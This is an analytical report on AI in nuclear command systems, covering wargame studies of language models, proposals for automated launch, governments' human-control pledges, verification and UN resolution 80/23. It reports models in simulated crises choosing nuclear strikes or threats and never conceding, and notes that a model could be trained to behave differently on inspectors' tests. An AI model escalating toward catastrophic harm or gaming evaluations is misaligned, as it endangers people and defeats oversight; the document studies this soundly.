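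Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of fighting, were used in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear action with a more extreme one. The rule escalated GPT-5.2's final nuclear warning in one case and its expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

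GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. If the effect is real, it's a serious problem for testing such systems, because a model that seems restrained without a deadline could behave very differently with missiles on the way.

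The rules of the game probably explain part of the result, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Some scenarios also included a statement that the opportunity might not come again. In one game, Claude cited that statement as a reason to threaten a strategic nuclear strike. The study shows that these models will use nuclear weapons when a game rewards escalation, but it doesn't show how often they would recommend using them when the instructions are neutral.

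For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. Together, threats and use made up 8 to 23 per cent of the answers, depending on the model.

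The two sets of figures are less contradictory than they look, because a small risk per decision can add up in a long crisis. Payne's games had about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If every choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one. That accounts for some of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from differences in the rules, the opponent and the models.

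Jensen and colleagues' most useful finding for command systems is that models often answered the same question differently. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. A leader who asked twice could get a recommendation to threaten nuclear war the first time and something milder the second. Consistency alone is not enough, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

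The answers also depended on details of the question. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy, not bias. The language of the prompt matters too, and it's hard to think of a strategic reason why it should. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in a game against a rival without nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when the prompt had them reason in Japanese rather than English.

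None of these games can show how a real command system would behave. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Software that classifies missile tracks doesn't reason about credibility or territory, so it would make different kinds of errors. A system for real use would also have its own training, data and instructions, and officers would question its advice. The 2026 studies had no human players for comparison. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found that language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but that game had no nuclear options.

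The games are most relevant to AI that writes assessments or ranks options for a leader. They give good reason not to rely on a single answer from such a system, but they provide very little evidence about whether a machine or a President would have handled the 1983 false alarm better.

### Who would answer for a launch

The argument from responsibility applies even if machines make no mistakes. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, cites a 1970s IBM training document which says that a computer should never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. O'Brien argues that a decision about the deaths of millions must remain a human one.

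A state is legally responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a computer program triggers the launch. Automation would make it harder to hold individuals criminally responsible, because a conviction in an international criminal court usually requires proof of intent or knowledge. If an automated system launched because of a sensor fault, the President who approved the system, the officer who switched it on and the engineer who trained it could each truthfully say that they had not meant to attack anyone.

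Legal accountability may not matter much in practice. A court might not exist after a nuclear war, and a leader who expects to die has little reason to fear a trial. The moral argument seems stronger to me than the legal one only if responsibility affects the decision beforehand, for instance by making the person who has to give the order hesitate or ask another question. A leader who merely approves a machine's recommendation would be legally answerable without hesitating or asking anything.

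### Errors that nobody can undo

A country cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch, but an officer who wrongly dismisses a warning may still be able to correct the mistake when more information arrives. Whether to launch immediately therefore depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on the chance that the warning is genuine.

If a double alarm is genuine 9 per cent of the time, there are about ten false alarms for every real one, so an immediate launch makes sense only if waiting during a real attack would be at least ten times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. That is very hard to believe if the country has submarines that can retaliate later. A country that would lose all its weapons in the first strike has more to lose by waiting, and its leaders would be under much greater pressure to launch on the same warning.

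The argument that a mistaken launch is irreversible supports waiting, but not necessarily human control. A president can also make an irreversible mistake, and engineers could program a machine to wait. But the usual reason for automating a launch is to act sooner, and a system that waited for certainty would lose most of that advantage.

### The proposal for an automated American response

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued against reserving the launch decision to humans. They warned that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, might leave a President with six minutes at most to decide. They suggested that the President choose responses in advance. AI would then detect an attack, decide which response fitted it and direct the forces. Unlike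 Russia's Perimeter, the system would act on its own assessment of incoming missiles without waiting for a nuclear explosion.

They were less committed to the idea than the title suggests. They also discussed forces that could better survive a first strike, a policy of attacking first on warning, and placing weapons close to an adversary's borders to force it into arms control talks. They admitted that AI's failures are "numerous". They wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions rather than which solution the United States picked.

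O'Brien disputes that the time to decide has shrunk so much. He points out that a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than a ballistic missile over a long distance, so it gives leaders more warning, even if they can't tell exactly where it will land. He considers cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington a danger, but not a new one. He would rather protect the President's ability to decide, for example with mobile command posts or by restoring mid-air refuelling to the next presidential aircraft.

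O'Brien also doubts that automation would work when needed. Adversaries have strong reasons to feed false information to sensors before a war and to attack sensors and communication links once it begins. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the success of computers at the board game Go, but Go players can see every piece, while a command system under attack would have to decide with incomplete information.

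Lowther and McGiffin answered some of these worries in a 2024 follow-up in War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They proposed having several algorithms of different designs assess the data, with a person stepping in if the algorithms disagreed. This precaution is sensible, but as with two sensors, it works only if the algorithms fail for different reasons.

The system would have two modes. In manual mode, it would show the President the response closest to one chosen in peacetime, and the President would decide, which is compatible with human final authority. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a response and authorise the launch. Lowther and McGiffin maintain that AI would not have decision-making authority even then, because the President had already chosen the responses. But the President would have decided only how to respond to a certain attack, and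 the machine would still have to decide whether that attack was taking place, the step at which the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 occurred.

### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

The strongest argument for automation is the one behind Perimeter, that an enemy could not escape retaliation by killing the leaders who order it. An article in War on the Rocks explains this using the ideas of Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about deterrence. If the other side knows that a "little black box" will respond automatically, it has less incentive to test its opponent's resolve. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

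However, the system would help only in the rare crisis when an enemy was considering such an attack, while it could raise a false alarm whenever it was switched on. Lowther and McGiffin would reduce that risk by using automatic mode only in a crisis. But adversaries also put their forces on alert, tamper with sensors and cut communication links during a crisis, which would give the system more unusual data to misread.

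Credible automatic retaliation could also encourage aggression. A second article in War on the Rocks notes that governments could use automated nuclear systems offensively as well as defensively. A leader might seize territory, switch the system on and dare others to respond.

People can stay in charge of retaliation even after a leader's death. Authority can pass to a successor, and submarines can survive while the successor decides. O'Brien suggests a "letter of last resort", a leader's sealed instructions to a submarine's commander in case the government is destroyed. As with an automated launch, the leader decides in advance, but the crew can wait, listen for signs that the government still exists and check whether an attack really happened. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. That is true, but an automated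 launch would not stop missiles already in the air. It could save those lives only by deterring the attack or by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired.

### Leaders who make mistakes

Critics of the rule are right that humans can make very bad decisions. In their 2024 article, Lowther and McGiffin point out that American presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would face the hardest decision of their life without practice, possibly while being rushed to a bunker. Lowther and McGiffin believe choices made calmly beforehand would be better.

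Intelligence staff make mistakes too. O'Brien recalls that in 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In the meantime, American commanders planned to bomb and invade Cuba while nuclear warheads were there.

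O'Brien sees this as a reason to use AI to sort intelligence, which the rule allows. It also allows presidents to join exercises and think through their options in peacetime. These measures deal with most of the weaknesses that Lowther and McGiffin describe, without an automatic mode. Neither these measures nor human final authority helps against a leader who is reckless or determined to start a war. A country could require a second official to agree to a launch, which would keep the decision with humans but slow it down.

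People may also fail to use the authority they have. Field describes a study in which pilots had said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence, then trusted one in a simulator and afterwards remembered evidence that had never existed. Horowitz worries that automation bias will leave a future officer in Petrov's position unwilling to use his judgement. Automation bias is a good reason not to treat the rule as sufficient, but it's a poor argument for automatic launches, which would remove any chance that someone doubts the alarm.

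### A distraction from disarmament

A supporter of disarmament could object to the rule for a different reason. A nuclear war that a President starts deliberately would kill as many people as one that a computer starts by accident. Governments that get credit for keeping humans in charge may find it easier to present their arsenals as responsible and put off giving them up.

Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is worded so that it is harder to cite as approval of nuclear weapons. It demands human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" and affirms that reducing nuclear risks is "not a substitute for nuclear disarmament". It also encourages research into AI that could help verify disarmament. A government could still use the human-control rule as good publicity.

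Whether the rule delays disarmament depends on diplomacy rather than the rule's wording. The 2015 NPT review conference failed well before AI in nuclear command became a prominent subject at these conferences, so disarmament talks had other problems. A nuclear-armed state that never intended to automate its launches would also give up very little by accepting the rule. That makes the rule easier to accept than disarmament but limits how much it achieves, since most of the danger from nuclear weapons comes from decisions that people would make themselves.

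## What nuclear-armed states have promised and whether it can be checked

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches: the United States, the United Kingdom, France and China. None of these promises is a treaty, and no outsider can check whether a government keeps them. Some cover more of the launch process than others, and a government could put AI into most of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) without breaking the narrowest of them.

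### The 2022 working paper

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest pledge in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for that year's NPT review conference. They promised to maintain "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ..." on the use of nuclear weapons, and called this long-standing policy. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review repeated the pledge in similar words that October.

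A working paper has no legal force. The three governments offered the pledge as one of several measures for the conference to endorse, but Russia blocked the final document, so the pledge remained a promise by three states.

The word "informing" extends the pledge to warning and assessment as well as the decision itself. How far it applies is unclear, because the paper does not define "critical" and an officer who only watches a screen is arguably involved. Software that removes false missile tracks seems clearly critical, since the leader would never hear about a real missile if the software removed it, but a defence ministry could claim that it only tidies the data.

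The same paper contains a promise to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". A real human decision requires time, which none of the later pledges mentions. The promise is hard to reconcile with American plans that keep open the option of launching before an enemy's warheads land.

### The nuclear clause in the American declaration

On 16 February 2023 the US State Department published a set of principles on military AI and invited other governments to endorse them. The clause on nuclear weapons repeated the formula of the 2022 working paper, which requires human involvement but doesn't exclude AI. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*, published that week, overstated the clause by describing it as keeping AI out of any involvement in the use of nuclear weapons.

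CNAS (2024), a think tank in Washington, wrote that the nuclear norms in the original version of the declaration had been removed, and urged the United States to seek consensus on them again. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarizes the November 2023 version. The summary lists oversight, testing, safeguards and staff training but does not mention nuclear weapons.

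CNAS's appeal for consensus suggests that some governments would not sign the declaration with the clause in it, though American officials may have had other reasons for dropping the clause. The version without it had 32 endorsements by 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The declaration is not legally binding, and governments that endorse it promise nothing specific about nuclear launches.

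### The REAIM summits and the act of Congress

The United States had launched its declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action, which called human control and involvement especially crucial for the same "critical" nuclear actions as in the 2022 paper. About 60 states endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States, Britain and France. China attended the summit but did not endorse it.

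The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, had less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not. Both summit texts are voluntary. A government that did not sign the 2026 declaration has not withdrawn from the earlier text, but American support for the process was clearly weaker in 2026 than in 2024.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which Congress passed in December 2024, states as policy that AI should not compromise the validation of messages from command authorities or the need for "positive human actions" to carry out the President's decision. This is the only pledge here that a legislature has passed, so a new president can't drop it just by issuing a different statement. However, it sets no penalty and doesn't cover the information on which the President decides.

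### The China–US statement of November 2024

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China's official summary made the same point, as BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports. This was the two countries' first joint position on AI and nuclear weapons.

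The two leaders signed no agreement. Their governments published separate accounts of a conversation, which created a political commitment but no legal obligation or follow-up procedure. Officials from both countries had discussed AI in Geneva that May, reportedly without covering nuclear decisions, and the two countries' separate talks on nuclear arms had stalled.

The wording is much narrower than the 2022 paper's. It covers the decision but not the actions that inform it, so it would allow AI to detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response. That may be why China could accept it. The commitment matters mainly because it includes China, which had joined neither the 2022 paper nor the Seoul document.

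### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. During a May 2026 visit to China, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI again that September during trade consultations. Xi then visited Washington.

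The two governments announced the results of that visit in almost matching terms, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese text has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI", but the two terms mean the same thing here, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general and not in Yi Zeng's sense. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

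Neither the United States nor China repeated the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. China's account of the September meeting included the general principle that "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) interprets this as an echo of the nuclear statement, but a government could apply that principle to chatbots and power stations without having any view on nuclear weapons.

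In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include best practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Russian state media outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He did not mention nuclear weapons in that passage either.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's readout, published by Xinhua as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Bessent went further the next day, telling the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes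 a second version from him, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so on Bessent's account the two leaders accepted a rule that includes the 2024 one. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and Xi's published remarks don't mention military decisions. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since a technician who switches on an automatic system is involved in what it does, even without controlling it.

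Neither government has publicly disowned the 2024 statement, but the two have not reaffirmed it in writing. This may not reflect any change of view, since governments often leave old commitments out of a new text to save space. But a written reaffirmation would have taken very little effort and shown that the promise did not depend on Biden.

### Russia and the other four states

The leaders of Russia, the United States and China held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration, reprinted in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. None of its four points concerns AI. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* lists AI among the subjects on which the leaders pledged closer cooperation, but the declaration contains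 no such pledge.

President Vladimir Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The dialogue has no date or format, but it could still become a place to discuss human final authority with Russia.

Russia's published nuclear doctrine, last revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to its president. The doctrine does not rule out an automated system that the president has approved in advance, or explain Perimeter's role.

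India and Pakistan also specify who controls their nuclear weapons. India's 2003 doctrine allows only the civilian political leadership to authorise nuclear retaliation, through the Nuclear Command Authority. Pakistan's National Command Authority, which the Prime Minister chairs and which includes the military chiefs, is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. Both arrangements predate the current interest in AI. They imply that a human makes the decision but do not specify what software may do beforehand.

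Israel can hardly make a public promise about how it would launch weapons that it does not acknowledge having.

North Korea has come closest to publishing a policy that contradicts human final authority. Its September 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un full command, but it also says that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. This probably means that officers have standing orders to fire, since there is no public evidence that North Korea has a machine that could launch the strike. But the law would allow such a machine, and the government has a motive to build one because it has reason to fear a strike on its leader.

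### Which uses of AI each wording allows

The pledges fall into groups according to how much of the launch process they cover:

| Scope | Pledges | Uses of AI that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to use a nuclear weapon | China–US statement of 2024; by implication, Bessent's account of the 2026 agreement | Detecting and assessing an attack, ranking options, transmitting the order |
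| The execution of the decision | US act for fiscal 2025 | Anything before the President decides; help with execution, if people still have to act and AI does not weaken the checks on messages |
| Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | 2022 working paper; first version of the US declaration; Seoul document | Any of these tasks, if a person stays in control and involved; unsupervised work on tasks that are not critical, such as scheduling maintenance |
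| The whole NC3 system | None of these | |

Resolution 80/23 comes closer to covering the whole system, and none of the nine states voted for it.

The narrow 2024 wording is ambiguous even about what it covers, because governments could disagree about when a leader makes the decision. The proposal for an American "dead hand" counted responses chosen in advance as the President's decision. A government that took the same view could run a fully automatic system in a crisis and claim to have kept the 2024 promise. The 2022 wording is harder to evade, since no person would be involved when the machine judged that an attack had begun.

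Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed that China and the United States agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of automation. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes his proposal and one by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Jiang would also ban AI from attacking the other side's nuclear command systems on its own. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on those systems. These rules would cover a danger that the existing pledges don't, since a cyberattack on these systems could cause a nuclear war even if no launch decision is automated.

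### Why compliance is hard to verify

Traditional nuclear arms control limits physical objects. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data on their forces and notified each other of changes, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. Between inspections, satellites could monitor silos and submarine ports. The system worked for years because a missile is large, takes a long time to build and is in one place at a time. Inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

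A promise about AI is hard to check because it concerns what happens inside a computer. An inspector can't tell from outside a command centre whether a program is displaying a warning or acting on it. Counting the equipment wouldn't help, since the same servers, cables and screens would be there in both cases.

Even if a government let inspectors in and showed them the software, they would have to establish that it was the same software that ran the real system and that no second copy existed elsewhere. If the software included a trained model, they would have to test the model on examples, and the government might have trained it to behave differently on the examples inspectors were likely to use.

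Even a successful inspection would soon be out of date. A dismantled missile takes months or years to replace, while an operator could install a software update in minutes. The system in the American proposal just mentioned would comply in manual mode but not in automatic mode. Inspectors might find it in manual mode every time, and the government could still switch it to automatic on the first day of a crisis.

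Secrecy is the largest obstacle to verification. The details that would prove a human is in control, such as how orders travel, who authenticates them and what happens when a link fails, could also help an adversary block or forge a launch order. A state that fears a first strike would take a real risk by disclosing them, even if it had nothing to hide.

The United States and Russia made a similar promise in 1994, when they agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other. Neither could check the settings in the other's guidance computers, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The 2022 working paper still contains a version of that promise. Detargeting probably did some good, since a missile launched by accident might fall in the ocean instead of on a city, but it did almost nothing to restrain deliberate use.

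Hardware might be easier to check than software. A government could require two people to turn physical keys before a launch signal can leave a command post, and design the circuit so that no program can bypass the keys. It could show visitors a model of the device without revealing any codes. This would help only with checking the last step, sending the signal. The model would prove little about the real command posts unless inspectors could examine some of them. Inspectors also could not tell from the keys whether the people turning them had independent information.

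### Measures that would help a little

The 2026 agreements include no verification. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. War on the Rocks suggests judging the US–China dialogue as a set of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. By that lower standard, several things are worth doing.

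Governments could publish more of their doctrine. In their 2022 paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed themselves to transparency about policy and budgets. A useful statement would go beyond the principle of human control and list the functions that AI may not perform. It might require, for example, that every warning reach the leader by at least one route that doesn't use AI. Journalists, legislators and rival governments could then compare the list with contracts, job advertisements and budget requests. Such checks work much better for the United States, where contracting records are often public, than for China or Russia, so American officials might reasonably worry that the scrutiny would be one-sided.

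A state can review the safety of its own nuclear systems without giving foreigners access, so the reviewers can examine classified software, feed it false data and interview its operators. In the defence authorisation act for 2022, the US Congress ordered an independent review of the safety and reliability of American nuclear weapons, command systems and warning systems. Such a review can find a fault that would cause an accident, which is valuable whatever other countries do. It gives a rival little evidence, because the rival sees at most a summary written by the government under review. If all the nuclear-armed states announced that they had done one, each would at least know that the others had checked their own systems.

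Exchanges between militaries could address the problem of definitions. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have met periodically since a 2009 conference in London. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces Russia's announcement of a working-level meeting in Riyadh in February 2024, when Russia chaired the group and its relations with the three Western members were very poor. Officers from the five states could work through an invented crisis together and say at each step whether a person would have to approve it. They would not have to reveal any real system, and they might discover that they mean different things by "control". India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea don't belong to this group.

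The most concrete measure under way is the US-China channel for AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, then a shared threshold for notifying the other side, and probably technical staff. Sisson says in the same article that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. As of 17 November 2026, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

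A communication channel between governments cannot show that a country keeps humans in control of its weapons, but it could stop a malfunction from being mistaken for an attack. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese military network by accident, an early warning from Washington would give Beijing a reason to wait. But Washington would send the same warning if the intrusion were deliberate. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. That habit would help here, because a warning is easier to believe from officials who have been truthful about smaller incidents than when it is the first message they have ever sent.

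Messages also have to reach the right people. In January 1995, Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar operators. They thought the rocket might be a submarine-launched missile, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin before it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way if a finance ministry ran it, and its most visible American spokesman so far is the Treasury Secretary.

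### Whether an unverifiable pledge is worth anything

Sceptics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 and has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years. If a binding treaty couldn't prevent that, a promise in a press release seems unlikely to stop a military from acquiring software to automate launch decisions.

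The other view is that human final authority needs little checking because a government that breaks its promise mostly endangers itself. Cheating on a missile limit gives a state more missiles, but secretly automating launches raises its risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and it gains no deterrence unless it tells its enemies about the system. On this view, a state should not automate because a rival has, since that would only add a second source of accidents. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents made unverified promises to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, and Russia made its own pledge in January 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up. Both sides withdrew thousands of these weapons, partly because they no longer wanted them in the field. Western governments later questioned whether Russia had done everything it promised.

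The argument from self-interest is convincing in ordinary times, when governments have good reason to avoid automating launch decisions even without inspections. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a system with two sensors that shared some of their errors would launch by mistake on about 1 day in 100,000, while the chance of a real attack was 1 in 1,000,000 per day. If either kind of war would be equally bad, automation would add ten times as much risk as it could remove, even if it deterred every attack.

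In a severe crisis, the result can reverse. If the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000 per day, the same system would reduce overall risk as long as it deterred more than 1 per cent of attacks. The real threshold would be higher, because false alarms would probably become more frequent too. Still, a frightened government could persuade itself that the system was worth using. Even a promise made sincerely in peacetime would be under the most pressure then, and breaking it would take only a change of settings.

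A government has less reason to automate launch decisions if its submarines can retaliate after a first strike, because an automatic system then adds hardly any deterrence. This applies to the United States, Britain, France and Russia, and increasingly to China. North Korea has no comparable force, and those of India and Pakistan are small or still in development. The existing pledges therefore come mostly from the states with the least reason to automate, and checks would be most useful where governments have made the fewest commitments.

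Self-interest is also a much weaker guarantee for the broad pledge than for the narrow one. Using AI to assess warnings or draw up options saves time and reduces missed signals, and the danger builds gradually as officers come to rely on it. Competition gives each military a reason to go a little further than its rival. A government could drift away from the 2022 wording without deciding to, and its officials might not notice.

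The lack of verification is tolerable for the narrow promise of human control over launch decisions. Even an unchecked pledge gives an officer or a legislator something to cite when a contractor proposes an automatic mode, and it makes a violation more embarrassing if exposed. Neither the 2024 statement nor the agreement Bessent described in 2026 covers the actions that inform a decision, and a promise about those actions would not be worth much without internal reviews or a shared definition.

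## Human control of nuclear weapons in the General Assembly and treaty conferences

Each pledge so far came from one government or a small group that chose its own wording. Since 2025, states without nuclear weapons have tried to include human control in texts addressed to all the nuclear-armed states. They have done so in three forums with different decision rules: the General Assembly, where a majority is enough; the NPT review conference, which needs consensus; and the TPNW review conference, where the parties can agree on a text without any nuclear-armed state.

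### What resolution 80/23 asks for

Mexico led the work on resolution 80/23. It began consulting other governments in July 2025 and submitted a draft on 16 October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, all parties to the TPNW. The UN General Assembly catalogue lists ten more sponsors: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland. Klare describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command systems.

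The preamble's nine paragraphs give reasons and request very little. The first three state that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons would guarantee that nobody uses them, and that reducing the risks in the meantime is no substitute for disarmament. The fourth notes that states are putting AI into many kinds of military systems. The fifth sets out the main concern, that AI could reduce human control, distort the information behind a decision and leave less time to respond. The sponsors thought these effects most dangerous in the launch decision, where they could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use.

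The sixth paragraph lists technical weaknesses of AI, such as malfunctions, intrusion by outsiders and "hallucinations", which are false outputs that look plausible. It is the least careful part of the text, because it describes automation bias as affecting training data and algorithm design, when automation bias is a tendency of the people who use a system.

The next two paragraphs recall existing promises. One takes note of the China–US statement of 2024 and urges other states to make similar declarations. The other quotes the formula from the 2022 working paper but attributes it only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States also submitted the paper. The last paragraph of the preamble is about AI's possible benefits, mainly for verifying disarmament.

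The Assembly sets out what it wants done in four numbered paragraphs. In paragraph 1, it "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those with AI, until nuclear weapons have been eliminated. The Security Council uses the same verb in orders that states must obey, but an Assembly resolution on this subject is only a recommendation.

Paragraph 1 covers all of NC3, so it is broader than any pledge by a nuclear-armed state, but it doesn't ban any particular use of AI. A military could let software discard suspected false tracks and argue that the officers supervising the software are exercising control and oversight.

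Paragraph 2 urges "those nuclear-weapon States that have not yet done so" to publish policies committing them to keep command systems that include AI under human control and oversight, and to ensure that these systems do "not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The second commitment is ambiguous. An early-warning system arguably initiates a decision whenever it raises an alarm, since the leader would otherwise have nothing to decide. The sponsors presumably meant that software must not order a launch by itself.

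It is also unclear which governments paragraph 2 addresses. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon States" means only the five that the treaty recognises. But the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records India calling itself a responsible nuclear-weapon state and North Korea saying that its constitution gives it that status. Paragraph 1 avoids this problem because it refers to command systems rather than a category of states.

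The paragraph also asks these states to report to international forums on what they have done. Reporting would be voluntary and "without prejudice to national security", so a government could withhold anything it considers secret. This makes the request easier to accept, but most of what an outsider would need to know about a nuclear command system is secret.

In paragraph 3, the Assembly stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states would work out in existing disarmament bodies and at meetings of treaty parties. In paragraph 4, it decides to put the subject on the provisional agenda of its next annual session, which opened in September 2026. This is the only one of the four paragraphs that the Assembly could carry out without a nuclear-armed state's cooperation.

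Mexico assured the First Committee that the resolution had no budgetary implications and created no new mechanism. The UN was short of money that autumn, and the United States cited cost as a reason for opposing a new group of experts on verifying disarmament.

### The votes

The First Committee adopted the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the official United Nations record. Several delegations did not explain their votes until 3 November, which may be why sources differ on the date.

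The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but the Central African Republic had also voted against the draft in the committee. Mennesson and Harjani confirm that China, India and Pakistan abstained in December.

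At the UN, a delegation can ask for a separate vote on part of a text. Requests for votes on this draft came from the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a list kept by a disarmament group. The committee voted separately on the preamble's list of technical weaknesses, which it kept by 94 votes to 8 with 47 abstentions, and on the agenda item in paragraph 4, which it kept by 101 to 7 with 43 abstentions. The nuclear-armed states voted as follows:

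| State | Technical weaknesses (committee) | Agenda item (committee) | Whole text (committee and Assembly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Against |
| France | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
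| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Abstained |

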